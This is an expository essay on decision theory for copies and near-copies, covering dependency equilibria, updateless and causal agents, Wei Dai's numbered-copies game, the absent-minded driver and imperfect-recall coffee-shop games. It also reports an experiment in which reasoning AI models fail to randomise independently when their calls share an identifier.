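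An agent may also lack a correlation that its successor would have. In another example from Finnveden, Alice and Bob each deploy an agent that can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can deploy either an updateless agent or one that always defects. She gives probability 1/2 to Bob deploying an updateless agent, which would almost certainly act as hers does. Her updateless agent would therefore value cooperating at about 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4, so it would cooperate. But Alice is an evidential agent, and if she thinks her choice of agent is no evidence about Bob's choice or about what his agent will do, she deploys the defector, because deploying a cooperator would cost her $1 without making her any more likely to receive $10.

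### Dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed an equilibrium concept for players who treat their own acts as evidence about the others' acts. In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), he says he wanted to show how cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma could be rational.

The concept starts with a joint probability for every combination of acts. For two players, the value to player 1 of an act a is its conditional expected payoff:

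E₁(a) = Σ_b u₁(a, b) · P(b | a)

The joint probabilities form a *dependency equilibrium* if every act a player might choose has the highest conditional expected payoff available to that player. P(b | a) may vary with a in a dependency equilibrium, whereas it is the same for every a in a Nash equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, let mutual cooperation and mutual defection each have probability 5/14, and let each of the two mismatched outcomes have probability 1/7. If one player cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 5/7, so cooperating has an expected value of 3 × 5/7 = 15/7. If one player defects, the other defects with probability 5/7, so defecting has an expected value of 5/7 + 5 × 2/7 = 15/7. Both acts are equally good, so these probabilities are a dependency equilibrium. The evidential agent is indifferent at this same 5/7 probability of matching the other player.

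If both players are certain to cooperate, calculating the probability of the other's act given a defection involves dividing by zero. Spohn dealt with this by taking a limit of joint probabilities in which every outcome is possible. Suppose defections become ever rarer, but the other player still defects in half of those cases. Defecting is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3, the same as cooperating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because if cooperation becomes ever rarer but the other player still cooperates in a third of those cases, cooperating is worth 1, the same as defecting.

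Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency equilibria*, find the same two equilibria in a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, along with a curve of mixed equilibria that connects them. Their definition is broader than Spohn's because it lets the limiting sequence use numbers that are not genuine probabilities. It also counts as equilibria the outcomes in which only one player cooperates. No ordinary beliefs could support those outcomes, since the exploited player gets −10 in their version and defecting always yields at least −5.

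A game can have a great many dependency equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) contrasts a typical game's isolated Nash equilibria with the high-dimensional set that contains its dependency equilibria. Dependency equilibria also differ from correlated equilibria, in which each player takes the others' behaviour as given when deciding whether to follow a recommendation. According to Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria and the Casual Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), mutual cooperation is the Pareto-optimal dependency equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, meaning no other dependency equilibrium improves one player's payoff without reducing the other's.

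Spohn recognised that such equilibria seem to conflict with ordinary ideas about causation. They show that cooperation is consistent with beliefs both players could hold, but not that players ought to hold those beliefs. Two near-copies who expect their acts to be independent will both defect. What they see afterwards will not correct that expectation, because neither learns what the other would have done if both had reasoned differently.

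### When both players have seen the signal

A high rate of matching can come from a public signal instead of shared reasoning. Suppose two strangers play the prisoner's dilemma after a public coin toss. Each habitually cooperates on heads and defects on tails, and each independently follows this habit 90% of the time. They match when both follow the habit or both depart from it, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. An evidential agent who knew only this figure would cooperate, since 0.82 is above the threshold of 5/7.

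Once the agent has seen the coin, its act carries no more information about the stranger's. On heads the stranger cooperates with probability 0.9, whatever the agent does. Cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting is worth 4.6. On tails the stranger cooperates with probability 0.1, so cooperating is worth 0.3 and defecting is worth 1.4. The evidential agent defects in both cases. The signal *screens off* one act from the other, which means that for each value h of the signal

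P(b | a, h) = P(b | h)

Near-copies' acts can remain correlated after they see the same coin, because they learn which situation they are in but not how their reasoning about it will come out. An evidential agent whose near-copy matches it with probability 0.9 after heads still has a reason to cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) has a formal counterpart of this. It extends its own equilibrium concept with a device that sends messages to the players, and recovers Spohn's dependency equilibria. The construction takes the players' beliefs after a message from Spohn's conditional probabilities, so a player's act can still be evidence about the others' acts.

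For an updateless agent, the answer depends on whether the other player's policy varies with the agent's. The table gives the value of each policy against a stranger with the 90% habit and against an exact copy, which always follows the same policy as the agent.

| Agent's policy | Against the stranger | Against the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.50 | 3 |
| Cooperate on heads only | 2.05 | 2 |
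| Cooperate on tails only | 2.45 | 2 |
| Always defect | 3.00 | 1 |

The updateless agent always defects against the stranger. Although it has not updated on the coin, the stranger's habit is the same under its prior whatever policy the agent picks. It always cooperates with the copy, whatever the coin shows.

The coin becomes useful if the agent doesn't know whether it faces the copy or the stranger. Let s be the probability that the other player is the copy. On heads, cooperating gains 2 against the copy and loses 1.9 against the stranger, so cooperating is better when s is above about 0.49. On tails, it gains 2 against the copy and loses only 1.1 against the stranger, so cooperating is better when s is above about 0.35. When s is between these values, the best policy is to cooperate only on tails. An evidential agent who updates on the coin reaches the same policy, because the toss doesn't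 change s and what happens on heads doesn't affect the payoffs on tails.

Updating and updateless agents can choose differently when the signal rules out the other's chance to reciprocate. Suppose a public coin decides who can help whom. On heads, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $10. On tails, Bob can do the same for Alice. As in counterfactual mugging, an updating Alice refuses once the coin has landed heads. An updateless Alice pays if Bob's policy is sure to match hers, because a policy of paying on heads then has an expected value of 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50. She refuses if Bob's policy is fixed regardless of hers, because paying on heads then lowers her expected payoff by $0.50 whether or not he would pay on tails.

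### Causal agents that might be simulations

Some causal theorists have tried to reach the ex ante best policy without treating acts as evidence about other acts. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may have simulated the agent. An agent who can't tell whether it is real or simulated might give probability 1/2 to each. If it is simulated, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If it is real, doing so costs $1,000. On average, taking one box is better by

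0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

so a causal agent with these beliefs takes one box.

Cooper and colleagues asked how far this approach extends. They call a policy *ratifiable* if an agent who expects to follow it at every other decision point sees no act as better than those the policy prescribes. They also need a rule for *self-locating beliefs*, the agent's beliefs about which decision point it now occupies. They start with *generalised thirding*, which makes the probability of each decision point proportional to the number of times the agent expects to occupy it.

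The method can be tried on the prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy, where the agent cares about the original's payoff whichever of the two it is. Let the policy be to cooperate with probability p, and let the two players randomise independently. Each position occurs once, so the agent gives each of them probability 1/2. If it is the original, cooperating costs 1 + p. If it is the copy, cooperating raises the original's payoff by 3 when the original cooperates and by 4 when it defects, which averages 4 − p. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore

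½(4 − p) − ½(1 + p) = ½(3 − 2p)

This is positive for every p from 0 to 1, so the only ratifiable policy is to cooperate with certainty. Evaluated from the prior, the policy is worth 1 + 3p − p², which is also highest at p = 1. The causal agent reaches the cooperative policy even though it never counts its act as affecting both players at once. The argument would fail if the copy cared only about its own payoff.

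Independent randomising can also change which policy is best. Suppose the other player is a near-copy that simulates the agent half the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin, which gives r = 0.75. The agent then makes one real decision and, on average, half a simulated one, so the probability that it is simulated is 1/3. The best policy is to cooperate with probability 3/4, which is worth about 2.28, compared with 2.25 for always cooperating and 2 for always defecting. At that policy, cooperating rather than defecting raises the agent's expected payoff by 3.25 if it is simulated and lowers it by 1.625 if it is real. Weighted by their probabilities, 1/3 and 2/3, these effects cancel, so the causal agent is willing to randomise.

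Piccione and Rubinstein showed that every ex ante best policy is ratifiable under generalised thirding when all the other decision points belong to exact copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues extend this to cases where the others' policies depend on the agent's in more complicated ways. Their general method works whenever this dependence is differentiable. A policy is then ratifiable exactly when no small shift of probability towards any act would increase its ex ante value.

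The best policy always passes this test, but worse policies can pass too. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea faces a twin, Theodora, who decides twice without remembering her first decision. Theodora's cooperation counts only if she cooperates both times. In one version, Theodora acts as if she had simulated Dorothea three times and then followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea has three ratifiable policies: to defect, to cooperate with probability of about 0.36, and to cooperate with probability of about 0.88. The policy at 0.88 is the best available, with a value of about 2.19, and the one at 0.36 is the worst, with a value of about 1.68. Under the theory, the agent has no reason to leave the best policy, but is not required to choose it over the other ratifiable ones.

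The agent may also need to consider that it might be someone who observes something different. If twins wear shoes of different colours and each is sure of being the one with the shoes it sees, neither can think that it might be the other. Causal decision theory may then fail to support cooperation, even though their choices are still correlated. Cooper and colleagues therefore let an agent give some probability to being in a position with other observations. When there are several observations, they apply the method to each in turn while holding the rest of the policy fixed.

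For these results, Cooper and colleagues assume that the dependence doesn't jump suddenly as the agent's policy changes. They prove that without this assumption, no reasonable rule for self-locating beliefs supports the best policy in every case. They also assume that, once everyone's policy is fixed, each decision point makes its own independent random draw.

The second assumption matters because a causal agent considers changing only one draw at a time. If the draws are independent, a small change in the policy has the same effect as the sum of the separate changes at each decision point. If the draws always match, changing the policy changes all of them together, and the causal agent ignores this joint effect.

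Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which an agent can pay $1 to take box 1 or box 2, or take neither for free. A predictor first simulates the agent. If the simulation takes one box, the predictor puts $3 in the other. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor puts $3 in a box at random. The agent and its simulation follow the same policy, and any coin they use either lands independently for each or always lands the same way for both.

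| Policy | Separate coins | Matching coins |
|---|---|---|
| Take neither box | $0 | $0 |
| Always take box 1 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Toss a fair coin to choose a box | +$0.50 | −$1 |

With separate coins, the simulation picks the other box half the time, so the agent wins $3 with probability 1/2 and gains $0.50 on average after paying. Choosing by coin flip is then the best policy and the only ratifiable one under generalised thirding. With matching coins, the simulation always picks the same box as the agent, so the agent's box is always empty and the best policy is to take neither box.

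The causal agent cannot settle on that policy. If it expects to take neither box, it thinks the simulation took neither, so each box contains $3 with probability 1/2. If it is real, it expects to gain $0.50 by taking a box. If it is simulated, taking a box makes no difference, because it expects the real agent to take neither. It therefore prefers to take a box as long as it gives any probability to being real.

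The agent does no better with other expectations about its simulation. If it thinks the simulation is more likely to take box 1, it assigns a probability of at least 1/2 to the money being in box 2, so taking box 2 looks better than taking neither. The agent pays $1 to take box 2, but its simulation does the same, which leaves the box empty. If an updateless agent's prior assigns probability 1 to the two draws matching, it values either box at −$1 and takes neither.

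## Copies that must act alike or take different roles

The box-taking agent failed because its simulation always picked the same box, and the money was in the other one. Copies have this problem in any game that rewards them for acting differently, even if they all want the same outcome. In 2010, Wei Dai found a small game of this kind that his theory could not solve, so he revised the theory.

### Two numbered copies

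Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees its own number and then chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

Both copies run the same program, so one policy governs both. There are four deterministic policies:

| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
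|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A on 1, B on 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B on 1, A on 2 | B | A | $10 |

UDT1 does not draw up this table. In McAllister's account, a UDT1 agent that has received input X scores each output Y by adding up M(X, Y, E) · U(E) over all the ways E that the world might run, then returns the output with the highest total. Copy 1 therefore asks what would follow if the program returned A on input 1. The payoff also depends on what the program returns on input 2, so the copy needs a view about that too. Dai argued that neither of the available views works.

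If returning A on input 1 implies returning A on input 2, then by symmetry, returning B on input 1 implies returning B on input 2. The copy then cannot win with either letter, so both are worth nothing.

Suppose instead that returning A on input 1 implies returning B on input 2, and the other way round. Both letters now seem to be worth $10. Copy 1 has no reason to prefer either, so it might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and might as well choose A too, so they get nothing instead of the $10 each expected.

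A UDT1.1 agent chooses a policy before considering its own number. It evaluates the four policies, finds two that are worth $10, and takes whichever comes first in a fixed order. Then it looks up the letter that the policy assigns to its number. If "A on 1, B on 2" comes first, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. Both copies choose the same policy because they do the same calculation, which doesn't depend on their numbers. The agent needs to do this calculation only once, whatever inputs arrive later.

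The copies need a fixed order to choose between the two good policies. If each copy tossed its own coin instead, they would pick different policies half the time. Copy 1 might follow "A on 1, B on 2" while copy 2 followed "B on 1, A on 2", and both would choose A. Any order works if both copies use it, and exact copies will, because the order is part of their program. Agents with different programs would have to agree on an order, which is as hard as agreeing on what a coin toss means. Dai called his repair straightforward only for agents that already have the same source code and preferences.

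### Could correlation have been enough?

Some readers thought the game was too easy to be a problem, and one explained how he would choose. Dai replied that he wanted to know whether an agent could find the right choice from *logical correlation* alone, meaning from what its own output implies about the outputs of other runs of the same program.

Another commenter made a better objection. UDT1 doesn't specify the mathematical intuition M, so a designer can supply one that solves the game. Suppose M makes copy 1 certain that A would win and B would lose, and makes copy 2 certain of the opposite. Copy 1 then chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and both are right. A critic called this cheating, because the designer had chosen the strategies first and then written them into M. The commenter conceded that nobody knew how to derive such an M, but maintained that a UDT1 agent could have one and would then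 succeed.

The example shows that UDT1 allows the agent to succeed, but it doesn't explain how the agent would do so. Copy 1 behaves as if copy 2 will choose B whatever happens, and copy 2 behaves as if copy 1 will choose A. Each expectation confirms the other, as in a Nash equilibrium. An M with the letters reversed would work just as well, and UDT1 has no way to choose between them. If the two copies used different Ms, they would lose.

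Dai had hoped that agents with different goals might reach a fair outcome if each pursued its own goals and took logical correlations into account. Since correlation was not enough even for two copies with the same goal, he suspected that this could not work in general. He suggested specifying a fair way to merge the agents' preferences directly, and then working out how to get agents to join.

### Selecting an equilibrium or reaching one

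In the comments on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, cousin_it and Abram Demski disagreed about what Dai's fix to UDT1 had achieved. Demski thought choosing a whole policy was a way of choosing among equilibria. cousin_it thought it corrected how UDT1 handled observations, and offered two games with buttons to separate the two ideas.

In one game, Alice and Bob each win $100 if both press button 1 and $200 if both press button 2. The game has two equilibria, so the players need to select the better one, but cousin_it said that UDT1 could already do this. In his version of the theory, an agent acts only on facts it can prove. If Alice and Bob run the same program and have the same observation, each can prove that the payoff is $200 if every instance with this observation presses button 2.

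In the other game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. Each player wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better whatever the other player does, so the game has only one equilibrium, but UDT1 cannot find it. A UDT1 player told to press button 1 looks for a proof that the payoff is $500 if every instance with this instruction obeys. No such proof exists, since the other player may have received the other instruction. A UDT1.1 agent can prove that the policy of obeying either instruction earns $500. It can also rule out the alternatives. For example, if separate fair coins determine the instructions, always pressing button 1 is worth $175 and always disobeying is worth nothing.

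Demski did not see why the second game needed UDT1.1. He thought a player should obey unless it believes that its own obedience makes the other player's less likely. The payoffs support the stronger claim that obeying is never the worse choice, since obeying and disobeying would both earn $100 even if the other player were certain to do the opposite. cousin_it answered that Demski was thinking of agents that use probabilities, while cousin_it preferred to study agents that rely on proofs. He concluded that UDT1.1 makes more equilibria reachable for proof-based agents but does not select among them.

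Demski also said that UDT1 solves the first game only if one assumes that Alice's and Bob's choices are correlated in the right way. Agents that each decide unilaterally may settle in a poor equilibrium, as in a stag hunt, where hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone. His point holds even for cousin_it's proof-based agents. If Alice's room is red and Bob's is blue, a proof about every instance that sees red walls does not establish what happens in the blue room. UDT1 then cannot solve the first game either, although UDT1.1 still can.

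cousin_it had another argument that tie-breaking is not the main point of UDT1.1. In a variant of Dai's game, both copies prefer one way of choosing differently to the other. There is no longer a tie between policies, but a proof-based UDT1 agent remains stuck, because its own letter still does not determine the payoff.

The result is different when the copies assign probabilities to each other's choices. Suppose "A on 1, B on 2" pays $12 and "B on 1, A on 2" pays $10. If copy 1 thinks that copy 2 will choose B with probability q, then A is worth 12q and B is worth 10(1 − q), so A is better when q is above 5/11. Copies that treat each other's letter as a fair coin toss therefore get the $12. But if each confidently expects the worse arrangement, they get $10, and neither can improve on it alone. For agents like these, ranking whole policies does select an equilibrium, as Demski said. cousin_it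 conceded that the distinction might blur for agents with a mathematical intuition, and thought nobody could be sure without a formal account of that intuition.

He also proposed a rule that does not refer to the agent's own program. In a common-payoff game, each agent should follow the simplest of the Nash equilibria that give everyone the highest expected utility. In Dai's original game, the two winning policies look equally simple, so different programs would still need a common way to break the tie.

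### Copies with nothing to tell them apart

If Omega does not number the copies, UDT1.1 has only two deterministic policies to compare, "always A" and "always B", and both lose. Bunthut, a LessWrong writer, illustrated the problem with two penny games. In each game, two players choose heads or tails. They earn 1 in the matching game if they choose the same side, and 1 in the mismatching game if they choose different sides. Otherwise they get nothing.

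Exact copies always win the matching game. One copy can choose heads because "heads" comes before "tails" in the alphabet, and the other will choose heads for the same reason. In the mismatching game, any reason for one copy to choose heads is a reason for both, so they always lose unless they can flip independent coins.

This is odd because the games differ only in their labels. Swapping the names of the second player's "heads" and "tails" turns every match into a mismatch. Classical game theory treats such games as equivalent, and strangers who toss separate coins win either game half the time. Bunthut concluded that no decision theory for copies can give a neater game theory than the classical one, because any such theory breaks a condition that classical theory satisfies.

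One commenter answered that whether two games are equivalent depends on what the translation between them has to preserve. Swapping the names preserves the payoffs but not the fact that the copies always give the same answer. Suppose the copies sit at identical keyboards and win only if their answers differ. They will press the same key, so crossing the wires of one keyboard turns a certain loss into a certain win. Crossing the wires would not change the odds for strangers who each choose by tossing a coin.

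Another commenter came from distributed computing, which studies how multiple processors can work together while running the same algorithm. Reaching agreement and breaking symmetry are separate problems in that field, and a system that can solve one cannot always solve the other, so he was not surprised that copies win one game and lose the other. Bunthut accepted the distinction, but had only wanted to show that people expected too much of theories that reason about copies.

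Sudhakara and Nayyar (2023), in *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information*, study the same difficulty in control engineering. They require all the agents in a team to use one strategy, as a company might install one control algorithm in all its self-driving cars. In their simplest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and incur a penalty of 1 if they choose the same number. If they share a deterministic strategy, they always match and incur the penalty. If each flips a separate fair coin, the expected penalty falls to 1/2. If the designer could give them different strategies, one could always choose 0 and the other always 1, which would avoid the penalty without any randomness.

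A public signal does not help unnumbered copies to mismatch. Suppose that both see a signal h and then choose heads with probability p(h), each using its own coin. They mismatch with probability

2 · p(h) · (1 − p(h))

The probability that the copies mismatch is never more than 1/2, whatever the signal. If the copies have no coins of their own, p(h) must be 0 or 1, so they never mismatch. A change in the signal can only make them switch sides together.

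Demski pointed out that real surroundings usually provide more than this. In his view, one should ask whether the players can detect any physical difference between themselves or their environments. If they can see their own numbers, they can use them to choose differently. At a crossroads, a traffic light lets one driver go while the other waits because it shows different colours to drivers on different roads. If it showed every driver the same colour, identical drivers who could not tell the roads apart would all go or all wait. Demski suggested that practices such as reading entrails may once have served a similar purpose to traffic lights.

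### Making a difference and learning of it

Bunthut doubted that exact copies would gain anything from talking, because a copy that can work out what message it would send also knows what message it will receive. The commenter from distributed computing replied that this is no longer true once the copies have independent coins.

He described a standard method for electing a leader. Each copy tosses a fair coin n times, reads the results as a binary number, and sends the number to the other. The copy with the smaller number chooses heads and the copy with the larger one chooses tails. The numbers are the same with probability 2⁻ⁿ. In that case, each copy tosses once more to choose a side, which still succeeds half the time. The overall chance of success is

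1 − 2⁻ⁿ + ½ · 2⁻ⁿ = 1 − 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾

With one toss each before the exchange, the copies succeed with probability 0.75, and with ten tosses each they succeed more than 99.95% of the time. The method works because the coins make the copies different and each copy then learns from the messages which one it is. Without the messages, the copies may hold different numbers, but neither knows whether its own is smaller, so they succeed with probability at most 1/2.

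Copies that play repeatedly can do without the messages if they learn after each round whether they won. Each can toss its own coin every round until they first win, then keep repeating the side it chose in that round. They lose round k only if their choices have matched in all of the first k rounds, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. These probabilities sum to less than one over any number of rounds, so the copies expect to lose less than one round in total, however long they play. Each copy must remember its own choice but never needs to see the other's.

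Private memories can matter more to copies than to other teams. Sudhakara and Nayyar discuss systems in which each agent observes its own local state at each step. Agents that may use different strategies lose nothing by forgetting their past local states, but agents that must share a strategy may do worse as a team if they forget them.

### The absent-minded driver

Even if copies cannot choose differently from each other, they can sometimes get a tolerable result. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz described such a game in 2008. In the version in *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, two players each choose option 1 or option 2. Each earns 2 if they choose differently, 1 if both choose option 2, and nothing if both choose option 1. The players are perfect duplicates in duplicate environments, their universe is deterministic, and they know all this.

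The duplicates will certainly choose alike, so an evidential or updateless agent compares getting 0 if both take option 1 with getting 1 if both take option 2, and takes option 2. A causal agent has no stable choice, because its duplicate will choose the same option and it would then rather have taken the other one. It can earn 2 by taking option 1 if it is sure the other will take option 2, but it does better with option 2 if it is sure the other will take option 1.

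Now let the duplicates have independent coins, and let c be the probability that each takes option 2. Their expected payoff is

2 · 2c(1 − c) + 1 · c² = 4c(1 − c) + c²

This is also the expected payoff of Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver, who wants to leave the motorway at the second exit but cannot tell it from the first. The driver at the first exit and the driver at the second are like two copies. They observe the same thing and follow the same policy, but to get home, one must continue and the other must exit.

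The table shows what happens if the driver uses a coin in different ways, with the payoff of each outcome in brackets.

| How the driver decides | First exit (0) | Second exit (4) | Past both (1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One fair toss for the whole drive | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| A fresh fair toss at each exit | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| A fresh toss at each exit, continuing with probability 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |

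A single toss for the whole drive never gets the driver home, because it makes both decisions the same. Its expected payoff is the probability of continuing, which is at most 1. With a fresh toss for each decision, the driver can do no better than the last row of the table.

Dai's LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver* writes the problem as a small program that calls the agent's algorithm at each exit with an independent random string. The agent does best by exiting on one third of all possible strings. If the program supplied the same string at both exits, the payoff could not exceed 1. Many policies tie for best, since it doesn't matter which third the agent picks. The tie is harmless here, because the chance of getting home would be the same even if the driver used a different third at each exit. Dai's numbered copies, however, lose if they break their tie in different ways.

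If the exits were numbered, the driver would get home every time and earn 4. The driver could do the same by placing a coin heads up on the dashboard, turning it over after passing an exit, and taking an exit only when the coin shows tails. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such devices because the driver would be using the coin as a memory rather than as a source of randomness.

### Reconsidering at the exit

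The driver can calculate all this before setting out. Piccione and Rubinstein found that a driver who reconsiders at an exit may want to change the plan, even though the driver expected to reach one.

Suppose the plan is to continue with probability 2/3. The driver reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, and so gives probability 0.6 to being at the first. If p is the probability of continuing at this exit and at any later one, the expected payoff now seems to be

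0.6 · (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 · (4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = 1/3. Switching to 1/3 seems to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan. But a driver who always continues with probability 1/3 earns only 1 on average, less than the 4/3 from the original plan.

A commenter on Dai's post noticed that the probability of 0.6 should change with p. With that correction, the best choice appears to be p ≈ 0.53, which is still not 2/3 and would give an average payoff of about 1.28. He explained that the formula gives too much weight to drives that pass both exits, because it counts their single payoff once at each exit.

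Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, derives the same figure and attributes it to the driver's beliefs. The calculation weights each exit by how often the driver visits it, so a driver who plans to toss a fair coin at each exit would give probability 2/3 to being at the first. Schwarz prefers a rule under which the driver's confidence in how the coin lands stays equal to the coin's known bias. For the fair coin, this gives probability 3/4 to being at the first exit. Under this rule, the payoff calculated at an exit is 4p − 3p², the same as before the drive, so the driver has no reason to change the plan.

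Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, also deny that there is a paradox, but for a different reason. They hold that the driver controls only the present decision and must take the decision at the other exit as given. If the driver expects to continue there with probability c, the value of continuing here with probability b is

(4b − 6bc + 4c) / (1 + c)

This rises with b when c is below 2/3 and falls with b when c is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, every b is equally good, so a driver who expects to follow the best plan can do so. Causal agents who treat one random draw at a time reach the best policy in the same way, and their method has the same weakness of possibly accepting worse plans too. Dai added that if the driver has no coin, the method accepts no plan, though always continuing is clearly the best available.

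An updateless driver works out the plan beforehand, or recomputes it at the exit, and carries it out. The driver doesn't need to assign a probability to being at either exit. Dai himself did not find this very satisfying as an account of what the driver knows. But the disagreement is about what the driver should believe, and all sides recommend continuing with probability 2/3.

### Which coin helps with which task

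The driver and penny games suggest when randomness helps copies that share a goal. The table gives the best payoff the copies can reach with each kind of randomness, with success in the matching and mismatching games worth 1.

| Task | No coin | Shared coin | Separate coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose alike | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose differently, with numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose differently, without numbers | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
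| Schwarz's game, or the driver's two exits | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |

The shared coin never improves on having no coin, as with any group that has one utility function. Separate coins help when the copies observe the same thing and would gain by acting differently. They are a poor substitute for knowing one's role, which would raise the second-to-last row to 1 and the last row to 2 for Schwarz's players or 4 for the driver. A copy that needs to match the other should not use its separate coin, because that would only make them differ.

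### Reasoning models that share an identifier

In practice, near-copies may share their randomness unintentionally. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested AI models that reason in steps before answering. These models are not updateless agents, but separate calls to one model resemble copies. In the main group experiment, four calls to the same model each chose whether to participate, without communicating. Their common goal was to minimise (f − 1/3)², where f is the fraction that participated. If each participated independently with probability 1/3, the average loss would be 0.056. When each call received its own random identifier or random number, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came close to this, with losses between 0.041 and 0.051. When all four calls received the same random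 identifier, 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected from independent choices. Their losses rose to 0.21 and 0.19, close to the 0.22 that would result if all four followed a single draw, and worse than the 0.11 from nobody participating. Both models tended to participate when the identifier, read as a number, fell in the lowest third of its range, so calls with the same identifier usually made the same choice. The original prompt had not asked for random choices. In a later test, Ezaki and colleagues told each agent to participate with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the others, but 61% and 69% of the groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous. Private random numbers worked much better. The two models and a third, GPT-6 Luna, participated exactly when their number was below 1/3, in all 768 answers.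 Having exactly one of the four participate would have cut the loss to 0.007, but the prompt gave the calls no roles with which to arrange this.

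## Copies facing an opponent

A shared coin cannot help copies that have the same goal and no opponent. It can help against an opponent who anticipates their policy, because the copies may then need to act alike without being predictable. A fixed rule makes them predictable, and separate coins stop them from acting alike.

### Two coffee shops

*Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) gives an example of a finite game that has no Nash equilibrium when players make a fresh random draw at each decision. cousin_it's LessWrong post *Cached correlated randomization* discusses a version that Jessica Taylor had summarised for him as a story about coffee shops.

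Alice has two copies with the same source code. Each copy goes to one of two coffee shops without contacting the other. Alice gains 5 if the copies meet, and loses 1 if Bob goes to the shop where they meet. Bob hates Alice, so his utility is the negative of hers. On the simplest reading, the loss comes off the 5:

| | Bob at shop 1 | Bob at shop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies at shop 1 | 4 | 5 |
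| Both copies at shop 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Copies at different shops | 0 | 0 |

Taylor's summary can also be read as giving Alice −1 instead of 5 when Bob turns up. That changes the amounts, but the game still has no equilibrium.

Suppose each copy tosses its own coin and goes to shop 1 with probability p, while Bob goes there with probability q. The copies meet at shop 1 with probability p² and at shop 2 with probability (1 − p)², so Alice's expected payoff is

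V(p, q) = p²(5 − q) + (1 − p)²(4 + q)

For any q, this is a U-shaped curve in p, so it is highest at one end. Always going to shop 1 is worth 5 − q, and always going to shop 2 is worth 4 + q. Alice therefore does best by sending both copies to the shop that Bob is less likely to visit. If Bob is equally likely to visit either shop, both fixed choices are worth 4.5, while having each copy flip its own fair coin is worth only 2.25, because the copies miss each other half the time.

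No pair of policies is stable. Bob wants to be where the copies meet, so if Alice settles on shop 1, he goes there. She then does better at shop 2, he follows her, and she does better at shop 1 again. If Bob instead tosses a fair coin, Alice does equally well at either shop, but once she settles on one, he does better by going there than by tossing the coin.

Numbering the copies doesn't help, although it solved Dai's game. Numbers let copies act differently, and these copies need to act alike.

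### The gap that a hidden coin closes

Alice can guarantee herself 4 by always using the same shop. She cannot guarantee more with separate coins. If p is at least 1/2, Bob's best reply is shop 1, and her expected payoff is 4p² + 5(1 − p)². This equals 4 at p = 1 and is lower for every other p in that range. By symmetry, she also gets at most 4 when p is below 1/2 and Bob replies with shop 2.

Bob can hold Alice to 4.5, but no less, by tossing a fair coin. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, in an ordinary finite game between two players with opposed interests, the most one player can guarantee equals the least the other can hold them to. Here the two amounts differ by 0.5.

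*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a game of this kind has an equilibrium exactly when the gap is zero, and that the gap is at most twice what players could gain by deviating from an approximate equilibrium. So whatever Alice and Bob do in the coffee-shop game, one of them could gain at least 0.25 by switching. The actual minimum is 1/3, which occurs when Alice always uses shop 1 and Bob goes there two times in three.

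Now let the copies share a fair coin that Bob cannot see. They both go to shop 1 on heads and to shop 2 on tails, which is worth

½(5 − q) + ½(4 + q) = 4.5

whatever Bob does. If Bob also tosses a fair coin, Alice cannot get more than 4.5 and Bob cannot bring her below it, so the two policies are in equilibrium.

| Alice's policy | Bob at shop 1 | Bob at shop 2 | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shop 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
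| Separate fair coins | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Shared fair coin, hidden from Bob | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

An updateless Alice doesn't need to find an equilibrium. She only has to rank policies, and her ranking depends on her prior about Bob. If she assigns him the same q whatever policy she picks, the earlier proof about signals applies. One of the fixed choices is then worth at least 4.5, and the coin adds nothing. If she instead expects Bob to work out her policy and play his best reply, a fixed choice is worth 4 and the shared coin is worth 4.5.

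The proof fails in the second case because Bob responds to the whole policy. If the coin lands heads and the copies go to shop 1, Bob may be at shop 2, because the policy would have sent them there on tails. A policy of always using shop 1 would also send the copies to shop 1, but Bob would be waiting for them there.

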